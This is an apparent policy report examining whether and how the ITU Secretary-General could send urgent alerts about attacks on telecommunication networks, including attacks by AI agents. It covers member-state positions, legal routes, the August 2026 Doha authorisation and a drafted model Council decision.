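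A government that wanted to act quickly could pay its contributions late or stop its voluntary funding for ITU projects. These threats are more realistic, especially from a large contributor. Late payment breaks the rules, because states must pay in advance (No. 168), but a state loses its vote only once it owes two years' contributions.

The budget probably does more to keep officials from preparing for an emergency than to deter them from acting in one. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) called for "zero nominal growth" in the unit of contribution, so each unit would buy less every year as prices rise. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Without funding for them, the ITU could miss the Friday-evening call even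 if no official had decided to stay silent.

The cost is still small for an organisation of this size. Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with a budget surplus, partly from using AI in translation. A rota of existing staff who take calls at home would also be much cheaper than a permanent desk. The Council would be more likely to object to what the money is for than to the amount.

### Five officials with separate mandates

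The Secretary-General cannot dismiss a Bureau director, because member states elect the directors in separate votes. The directors also manage the engineers she would need to send an urgent alert, unless she reassigns those engineers. A director who feared that a warning would damage the Bureau's relations with governments could argue against it for hours, or quietly tell those governments about it in advance.

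This weakness is more likely to delay a warning than to prevent it, because Bogdan-Martin can probably publish a factual notice without her colleagues' support. But if she published one against the advice of the standards and radio directors, critics would ask why the ITU's own technical chiefs had disagreed.

The make-up of the new team could also make a warning look partisan. Alexander, a former US official, welcomes the result as leaving democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership, although one of those nations, Bahrain, is hardly democratic. Russia won no senior post, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026), which cites diplomats saying that Moscow had wanted more control over digital technology. If a warning reflected badly on Russia, Moscow could easily attribute it to the officials' nationalities. If it concerned an American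 AI agent, other governments would wonder whether an American Secretary-General had softened it.

### What research on other secretariats suggests

Bauer and Ege (2016), in *Bureaucratic autonomy of international organizations' secretariats*, distinguished a secretariat's ability to form its own view from its ability to act on that view. The ITU could send a letter to every government within hours, but it would struggle to form its own view of the evidence.

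Formal freedom does not determine how officials behave. For *A Matter of Style?*, Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach (2020) interviewed staff at eight organisations about how actively they looked for new problems, promoted their own proposals and defended their organisation's position. They classed some secretariats, such as the International Monetary Fund's, as entrepreneurs, and others, such as NATO's, as servants that mostly respond to what members want. They did not study the ITU, which seems to act as a servant when it waits for instructions on satellite interference but seems to have acted more independently when it warned about Flame.

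Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) examines what happens after an organisation takes exceptional powers in a crisis, using cases from the UN Security Council, the European Union and the WHO. He argues that the organisation tends to keep these powers if it can persuade others that they were proportionate to the danger, and that otherwise critics can get them curbed. The ITU was not among his cases, but if the argument applies to it, officials who want to be able to warn again should keep their first warning modest.

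### What governments want from the ITU

Before the Doha conference, the ITU's members disagreed about its role, mostly its role in the Internet. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate in which some countries want the ITU to be more involved in Internet governance. The society is a non-profit that belongs to two of the ITU's Sectors but has no vote at the conference. It opposed making cybersecurity a priority theme in the ITU's strategic plan, and it supported ITU studies of AI only within the agency's technical remit.

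The European Union took a similar position in June 2026, when its ministers agreed that the ITU should stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating other organisations' work. They supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies to realise AI's benefits, but their text did not mention warnings. However, they also called for stronger cyber resilience in telecom networks and for more ITU expertise to help states with interference to satellite navigation. An EU government could therefore accept a technical notice about routers while opposing a general AI alert service.

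The United States has long wanted companies, civil society and governments to run the Internet together, without UN control. It has also been hostile to a UN role in AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Yet the United States nominated Bogdan-Martin, and *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) describes her as its preferred candidate. It might tolerate a warning from her about a particular attack, but it would probably resist any claim that the ITU oversees AI.

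China has supported ITU work on AI safety, at least on standards. A delegate from state-owned China Telecom led work on APT's *New Res (AI)*, a joint Asia-Pacific proposal for the ITU to develop standards for safe and trustworthy AI in telecommunications. Delegates from India, Malaysia and Iran assisted. Member states would control such standards at every stage, so the proposal is not evidence that China wants ITU staff to issue warnings on their own.

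Russia wants governments to have more say over the Internet and has used the ITU to pursue this. In April 2026 it sent the Council a proposal for improving the working group on Internet policy. A regional group of communications administrations, including Russia's, was also preparing proposals for Doha on the opportunities and risks of AI and on security in the use of technology, according to RCC (2026).

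Developing countries do not have a single position. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that a group of African states proposed changing how the ITU reviews the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty that requires the Secretary-General to relay notices of suspended service. Others wanted to end the reviews. Many poorer countries look to the ITU for training and equipment, and they might value a warning service more than countries with large cybersecurity agencies do.

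These positions leave few likely supporters for staff who want to warn about AI on their own initiative. Russia and China want the ITU to have a larger role, but under government direction. The United States and the EU are more comfortable with independent officials, but want them to do less.

The Doha conference does not seem to have changed this. CircleID reports that 158 of the 179 participating states signed the conference's Final Acts, but the ITU has restricted access to the text and has not publicly explained how members settled the disputes over its role. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General's account of the ITU's AI work has headings for solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy, but no heading for emergency warnings.

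### The case for restraint

The most familiar reason for officials to hold back is the risk of a false alarm, especially because the ITU has no record of accurate warnings to draw on.

How much the risk of error matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack. Suppose an operator would lose a weekend of engineers' time by checking its routers, and 20 times as much in an attack that the check could have prevented. A warning is then worth sending if it has more than a one in 20 chance of being right. The threshold would be much higher for advice to disconnect routers, because that could do as much harm as the attack. It should also rise if each false alarm makes operators less likely to act on the next one. The risk of error is therefore a poor reason to withhold a warning, though it is a good reason to ask for precautions that take little work and to state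 how sure the sender is.

Officials have a personal reason to be more cautious than this calculation suggests. Bogdan-Martin would be responsible for sending a false warning, but few people would blame her if she stayed silent and the attack spread, because few expect the ITU to warn them.

A warning could also blame a state. Officials can mostly avoid this by leaving out the suspected culprit, but a useful notice still has to name the vulnerable equipment, which identifies its manufacturer. If that is Cisco or Huawei, the American or Chinese government may see the warning as an attack on a national company. But national agencies name vulnerable products all the time, and the manufacturer usually wants its customers to protect themselves. Staff could phone the manufacturer before sending the notice, though they should not give it a veto.

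Losing governments' trust could do more lasting damage. The ITU depends on governments to report interference, share data and carry out its decisions, and a government caught off guard by a warning might stop cooperating on matters unrelated to AI. But governments also lose trust in an agency that knew of a danger and kept quiet. The ITU could reduce the risk by telling the governments concerned shortly before it sent a warning, without waiting for their permission.

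The hardest objection to answer concerns the dispute over the ITU's role. Governments that suspect the ITU of wanting more power would see an AI alert as a way of getting it, as critics of the Flame warning did in 2012. If those governments then cut the ITU's other cybersecurity work, poorer countries could lose years of useful help because of one warning. Officials could answer much of this objection by limiting the notice to attacks on networks. If an AI danger doesn't affect networks, careful wording won't answer the objection, and officials have good reason to leave the warning to somebody else.

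### The case for discretion

One argument for letting officials act alone is that every alternative would cause delay. Even a very fast Council session would take about a week, and defenders had only a couple of days to deal with the PHP flaws.

The ITU's delay would matter little in a case like PHP, where American and EU agencies sent warnings that any ministry in the world could read. A warning from the ITU would add more if the first government to notice an attack had no large agency of its own, or if ministries distrusted a warning from Washington or Brussels. The ITU can also write directly to all 194 administrations, including those that do not follow foreign agencies' notices.

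The other argument for discretion is that the state at fault could delay a collective decision, because the Council usually works by consensus. The United States and China both won seats on the new Council, and companies in those two countries build most of the world's leading AI systems, so a dangerous agent could well come from a country that would help decide whether to warn about it.

The Council could still outvote the state at fault if it were willing to abandon consensus. Leaving a decision to the Secretary-General alone also creates a weakness. A government that wants to stop a Council decision has to persuade several others, usually in front of one another, whereas it could lobby the Secretary-General in a private phone call and would only have to persuade her. She would find the pressure hardest to resist if it came from the government that had nominated her.

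This is a reason to make the pressure visible, which Bogdan-Martin could do without anyone's permission. In her written report to the Council's members, she could list every government and company that contacted her about the warning that night. A government that knew beforehand that she would do this would be more careful about asking her to stay silent.

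## How could member states authorise alerts in advance?

Governments could spare Bogdan-Martin much of this pressure by deciding before an emergency what she may send and when. She could then act once the stated conditions were met, without asking them again. In August 2026 the Council gave her an advance authorisation of this kind for a different type of emergency, just under four months after it first discussed the problem.

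### The Doha authorisation

By spring 2026, conflict in the Middle East had put the Doha Plenipotentiary Conference in doubt. In April, the ITU's secretariat promised the Council that it would review the danger with Qatar and the UN Department of Safety and Security four months before the conference. According to ITU, the secretariat would then convene the Council "if need be".

| Date in 2026 | Step |
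|---|---|
| Late April | The Council discusses Doha and the secretariat promises a review |
| 31 July | The Council's chair, Bosun Tijani, convenes an extraordinary session |
| 14 August | The Secretary-General's report comes out in English |
| 19 August | The other five language versions follow |
| 25 August | The Council meets for an afternoon and authorises the Secretary-General to move the conference |
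| 28 August | The ITU publishes a circular on the outcome |
| 9 November | The conference opens in Doha |

The Secretary-General's report, ITU's *Preparation for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference* (2026), compared Doha and Geneva as venues. Meeting in Doha would keep the conference on schedule, but some delegations might stay away or have trouble travelling. Geneva was more predictable, but meeting there would postpone the conference to 11 to 29 January 2027 and cost an extra 1.51 million Swiss francs.

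Governments responded late. Five of the seven documents listed in ITU's *Extraordinary session of the 2026 Council* (2026) date from the day of the session or the day before. These five include Qatar's own risk assessment and letters on behalf of the Arab and African groups. About 30 of the 48 councillors spoke in favour of Doha at the session, according to RCC.

The Council kept the conference in Doha but authorised the Secretary-General, Bogdan-Martin, to cancel it there, "in close coordination with the Council", if it became unsafe or impossible to hold. She had to take account of the UN security department's advice. If she cancelled, the conference would move to Geneva on the January dates. ITU's *Outcome of the Extraordinary session of the Council* (2026) followed three days later. Bogdan-Martin never had to use the power.

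### Was the August decision legally sound?

The legal basis for convening the session is unclear. Tijani wrote that he was acting at the Secretary-General's request, after several member states had raised questions with her. His letter cites the Convention only on travel expenses. Under No. 53, the chair needs a request from a majority of the Council's members to convene a session. No. 52 fits better because it lets the Council decide during its yearly session to hold an additional one. However, the ITU's summary of the April discussion describes a promise by the secretariat rather than a decision by the Council.

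The decision may also have been incomplete. Under Nos. 3 to 6 of the ITU Convention, the Council can propose a change to the place or dates of a Plenipotentiary Conference, but a majority of the member states must agree. RCC's account of the session mentions no plan to ask them. If Bogdan-Martin had cancelled the Doha conference in early November, she would have had about two months to consult them before the Geneva dates, and few governments would have refused when the alternative was no conference.

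The drafters of an authorisation for alerts should find out beforehand whose agreement it needs. A government that disliked a warning would look for any missing step, and there would be no time to fix it once an alert was needed.

### A model authorisation for alerts

The August decision had five parts, and each has a counterpart for an AI alert.

| Part | Doha conference | AI alert |
|---|---|---|
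| Named official | Secretary-General | Secretary-General, or her deputy in her absence |
| Trigger | Doha becomes unsafe or impossible | An attack on networks that could do serious damage before the Council can meet |
| Outside advice | UN Department of Safety and Security | Engineers from national cybersecurity response teams |
| Fixed action | Cancel, then meet in Geneva in January | Send a notice in a set format to all administrations |
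| Contact with the Council | "Close coordination" | Inform the chair, then report in writing |

A Council decision with these parts might read as follows:

1. The Council authorises the Secretary-General, or the Deputy Secretary-General in her absence, to send all member states urgent notices about attacks on telecommunication networks.
2. She may relay a notice if a member state or UN agency wrote it and agrees to be named, and if ITU staff have confirmed the sender.
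3. She may issue a notice in the ITU's own name if she has first-hand reports from at least two countries, has asked the technical panel for advice and has the consent of one Bureau director.
4. A notice that the ITU issues describes the affected equipment, the signs of an intrusion and possible precautions. It does not name a suspected culprit.
5. She informs the Council's chair before sending a notice, but does not wait for a reply.
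6. Each notice expires after 72 hours unless she renews it. Corrections go to the same recipients by the same route.
7. She reports to all member states within 48 hours of sending a notice.
8. This decision lapses after two years unless the Council renews it. It does not limit any power that the Secretary-General already has.

The text deliberately does not mention AI. Early in an attack, it may be impossible to prove that an AI agent is behind it, and engineers need the same information either way. Leaving AI out also keeps the decision within the ITU's telecommunications work, so governments could support it without agreeing on the ITU's role in AI.

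The technical panel in clause 3 would have to be new, since no UN body gives urgent advice on cyberattacks as the security department does on conferences. The Council could ask each of the six main regional telecommunication organisations to name two engineers from national response teams. If two of the 12 were on call at a time, each would serve one week in six, and if the two were in distant time zones, one of them would usually be awake. Bogdan-Martin would have to ask for the panel's advice but could overrule it, just as she only had to take the security department's advice into account.

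In the Friday-evening case, clause 2 would let her relay the government's warning as soon as staff had confirmed the sender. If the government wanted to stay anonymous, she would have to use clause 3, and the government's second-hand reports from abroad would not be enough to meet it. Staff would have to phone one of the other affected countries and get an engineer there to confirm the intrusions. That could take an hour or all night, so the government would have a good reason to let the ITU name it.

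### Where the comparison with Doha fails

The ITU's authority to decide where its own members meet is undisputed, but an alert concerns events on networks it does not own, in countries that may deny that they happened. The Council was also dealing with a single event 76 days away. Governments can much more easily give an official a narrow power for 11 weeks than a standing power to warn about unforeseen attacks, which is why the model decision expires.

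The facts would also be harder to establish. Anyone can see that an airport is closed, but an intrusion into a router may be visible only to the router's owner. Qatar had time to submit its own risk assessment before the Council decided, while a country or manufacturer affected by an alert might get only an hour's notice.

In one respect, though, the August power to cancel the conference was greater than the power needed to send an alert. Cancelling would have cost the ITU money and forced most of the world's governments to change their plans, whereas a ministry can ignore an alert.

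"Close coordination" would also be a poor phrase to copy, because it does not specify whether Bogdan-Martin needed the Council's consent, a conversation with the chair or only an email to the members. She and the Council could have settled this in the weeks before a conference, but if an alert had to go out on a Friday night, a member state could use the ambiguity to claim that she had to wait.

### Choices in the design

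#### Relay only, or also issue?

The Council would more readily accept a power only to relay alerts from governments. But no alert would go out if only a company had seen the danger and its government would not act, or if several frightened governments each waited for another to go first.

The model decision allows the ITU both to relay alerts and to issue its own, with stricter conditions for issuing. If the Council would accept only relaying, that would still be worth having, because the ITU could build a record of authenticating messages and reaching the right people before anyone asked it to judge a danger.

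#### A second official's consent

Requiring a second signature should catch some mistakes. It would also make an alert look less like one country's project, because the two officials would come from different countries.

The disadvantage is that the second official may not answer the phone. Suppose each official has an 80 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others. If the rule required the Secretary-General and one particular director, both would answer only 64 per cent of the time. If it required either the Secretary-General or her deputy, plus any one of the three directors, enough officials would answer about 95 per cent of the time. That figure would be lower in practice, because the five often attend the same conferences and might be on the same flight.

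A second signature also gives a government another person to lobby. Letting any one of the three directors sign reduces that problem, because the government would have to persuade all three to refuse. In the model, relaying a message needs no second signature, since the main thing to check is who sent it.

#### An objection period

The Council could ask to be able to stop each alert, for example by giving its 48 members two hours to object. If one objection were enough, the state responsible for the attack could block the warning. If 25 were needed, a member's failure to reply would help the alert go out, whereas under Convention No. 79 it works against sending, and alerts would rarely be stopped.

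A two-hour period at night would favour governments with staff on duty, mostly the larger ones. The draft would also reach 48 governments before the other 146, and one of those 48 might be behind the attack. A longer period would be fairer to small ministries but could use up much of the time a warning is supposed to save.

Expiry is a better safeguard than an objection period. Under clause 6, the first notice goes out at once and lapses after 72 hours, so governments have the weekend to tell Bogdan-Martin what they think before she renews it. An objection period would make more sense for riskier steps, such as recommending in the ITU's own name that operators disconnect a type of equipment. Even then, the Council should agree on the procedure in session, because Convention No. 54 restricts decisions by correspondence.

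#### Corrections

Each alert should carry a number and a version so that engineers can tell whether they have the latest one. ITU staff could use the Common Alerting Protocol, a warning format the ITU has already adopted, which has separate message types for updating and cancelling alerts.

Deciding who has to notice a mistake is harder. In a relay, the author should have to send an update every 24 hours, even if only to confirm that nothing has changed. If the updates stopped, staff would tell recipients. For a notice in the ITU's own name, one of the engineers on call could be assigned to look for evidence that the notice was wrong, because the officials who sent it might be slow to do so.

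#### The report afterwards

Convention No. 109 requires a written report only when the Secretary-General acts without a majority of her colleagues, and only to the Council's members. An alert goes to everyone, so the report on it should also go to everyone. It should contain the evidence she had, the advice she received, the time of each step and a list of the governments and companies that contacted her about the alert.

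She should also report requests she refused, because officials otherwise face little blame for staying silent. A yearly list of refusals, with sensitive details removed, would let governments judge mistaken refusals as well as mistaken alerts.

### Which decision could contain the authorisation?

The dates below assume that a government starts work in December 2026. The later ones are estimates.

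| Route | Earliest date | Who must agree | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal procedure | Within weeks | The Secretary-General | Organises existing powers; her successor can change it |
| Council decision | June 2027, or about a month with an extra session | A majority of Council members voting for or against | Entrusts a function to her, within the treaties |
| Plenipotentiary resolution | 2030, unless 130 states agree to an extraordinary conference | A majority of delegations voting for or against, though they usually seek consensus | Policy set by the full membership, within the treaties |
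| Treaty amendment | Adoption in 2030, entry into force probably in 2032 | Two-thirds of delegations for the Constitution, more than half for the Convention | Binding on the states that ratify it |
| Special arrangement | About a year | Only the states that join | Depends on its terms; covers only those states |

#### An internal procedure

Bogdan-Martin could start immediately by approving a duty rota, a contact list, a template and a rule about second signatures. These steps would not give her new authority, but they would remove several practical delays and show the Council what an alert would look like.

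She could then submit the procedure to the Council for information, as she did in March 2026 with a report on AI that members were asked only to note (ITU). Noting the procedure would not amount to approving it, but a government that had read it and raised no objection would find it harder to claim later that an alert was a surprise.

#### A Council decision

Under No. 104 of the ITU Convention, the Council may entrust functions to the Secretary-General. The Council's next ordinary session runs from 8 to 18 June 2027 (ITU), so a government would have to propose the agenda item by mid-April and submit its paper by 25 May.

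Preparing a draft in the usual way may be difficult. Because the Doha conference ended so late in the year, the secretariat proposed dropping the January 2027 meetings of the Council's working groups. The next meetings would run from 29 November to 10 December 2027, so a draft that had to go through a working group would not reach the Council until 2028. The secretariat suggested that groups working by correspondence, with clear deadlines, could do some of the work instead.

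A Council decision would answer a sceptical government's possible objection that the decision required under Article 10 of the 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations is missing. For states bound by those regulations, relaying a government's notice about attacks on international services could then become a duty. The Council could also add urgent notices to its list of documents for publication, which would settle the doubt about Convention No. 98.

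The Council gave staff a comparable task in its spring 2026 session, when it adopted a resolution on attacks against telecommunication networks in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan and asked for a damage assessment. The secretariat's interim report, listed by ITU (2026), is dated 7 October, about five months later. This suggests that the Council will let staff assess attacks on networks even during a conflict, although it wanted a report for later meetings rather than a warning.

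The Council could safely use its delegated powers to authorise notices about attacks on networks. A decision to authorise notices about AI dangers that did not affect networks would be open to challenge, even if all 48 Council members supported it.

#### A Plenipotentiary resolution

A resolution would carry more political weight, because every member state could take part in adopting it. It could also settle how to pay for duty staff. But the next regular conference is due in India in 2030, and an extraordinary one would take a lot of diplomatic effort for a decision that the Council could mostly make itself.

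A resolution would probably meet less resistance than a treaty amendment. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States opposed any change to the Constitution or the Convention and argued that members could change policy more efficiently by revising resolutions and decisions. This was a general position and does not mean it would support a resolution on alerts.

#### A treaty amendment

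Any member state may propose an amendment to the ITU Constitution, but the proposal must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens (No. 224). She must publish it at least six months before the opening. Delegations can suggest changes to it at any time during the conference (No. 225).

Two-thirds of the accredited delegations with the right to vote must support the amendment for it to be adopted (No. 227). If 179 delegations attended, as in Doha, and all could vote, 120 would have to support it. Absent and abstaining delegations would in effect count against it. The Convention, which contains most of the Secretary-General's powers, is easier to amend, because an amendment needs the support of only more than half of the delegations, or 90 out of 179.

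After the conference adopted a clause on alerts, states would still have to ratify it. The conference puts all its amendments to the Constitution into a single instrument, which each state must ratify in full or not at all (No. 229). The amendments apply from a date that the conference sets, and only between states that have ratified them. A government that objected to the clause on alerts might therefore reject every other amendment too, or accept the clause to get another amendment it wanted.

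Member states rarely amend the ITU Constitution. The marginal notes in the current text show no amendment from a conference later than 2010. An amendment would be the clearest way to extend the ITU's purposes to AI dangers in general, but it is more than is needed to authorise notices about routers.

#### A special arrangement among willing states

States that wanted alerts could set up a service without waiting for the others. Constitution No. 193 allows such arrangements, but only on matters "which do not concern Member States in general". The Secretary-General may act as depositary, the official who keeps the agreement and records who has joined (Constitution No. 76A). She may also manage the arrangement at the signatories' expense (Convention No. 102A).

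An opt-in arrangement would solve the funding problem, and states that distrust the ITU's role in AI could stay out. The members could agree on exactly what the Secretary-General may send them, who must be on duty and how to authenticate messages. The arrangement might be more useful with thirty governments that have staff on call at night than with all 194 member states if their alerts went unread.

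Critics could object that an attack on network equipment in several countries concerns member states in general. The signatories could reply that their arrangement covers only how they exchange warnings among themselves, a reasonable but not certain reading. They would also have to decide how to treat countries outside the group. If the arrangement kept warnings secret from those countries, a poor country could suffer an attack that its neighbours knew about. The signatories could avoid this by letting the Secretary-General forward any warning to all administrations, with its author's permission.

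### What did the Doha conference decide?

At the opening on 9 November, Bogdan-Martin told delegates that countries needed help with technologies developing faster than existing institutions could adapt, as 汪 (2026) reported in *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来*. The conference does not appear to have given her staff the power to issue warnings in response.

Gibson reports that members reached consensus on priorities for AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications. According to CircleID's summary of the ITU's closing announcement, governments want security and interoperability standards for AI, and better communications infrastructure for disaster response. They also agreed to cooperate on protecting cables and satellite networks through research, technical assistance and sharing operational practices.

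Sharing operational practices comes closest to sending an alert, but it means telling operators how others protect and repair networks. It does not give the ITU permission to warn them about an attack in progress. The restricted Final Acts could contain more explicit permission.

The proposals before the conference make a new warning power unlikely. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski counts six proposals to revise Resolution 214, the ITU's main resolution on AI. He describes five of them as modest: those from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and a group of China, India and Viet Nam.

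The sixth proposal, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence". It would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU work that supported the governance, regulation or ethics of AI. The United States was trying to narrow a resolution that had grown partly out of its own joint proposal with Canada in 2022. The closing announcement does not include the proposal's outcome.

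If delegates accepted the American wording, a general ITU service for AI warnings would be very hard to justify. The wording would have much less effect on a notice about attacks on network equipment, because issuing one would not involve regulating AI or judging anyone's ethics.

### The risk of asking

A failed proposal to authorise alerts could leave the Secretary-General worse off. At present she can argue that her power to publish information covers a factual warning. If the Council refused to give her an express power to issue one, her critics would answer that member states had decided the question.

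A carelessly drafted authorisation could do similar harm even if it passed. If it authorised only relaying, a government could argue that it ruled out everything else. Clause 8 of the model decision is meant to prevent that reading, and the decision's sponsors should not drop it to win a few more votes.

The sponsors could reduce the risk of defeat by sounding out Council members before the agenda deadline in April 2027 and by describing the proposal as a way to relay urgent notices about networks. If a large contributor such as the United States still opposed it, they would do better not to submit it. Bogdan-Martin could instead present her internal procedure to the Council for information, and the extent of her existing powers would remain open to argument.
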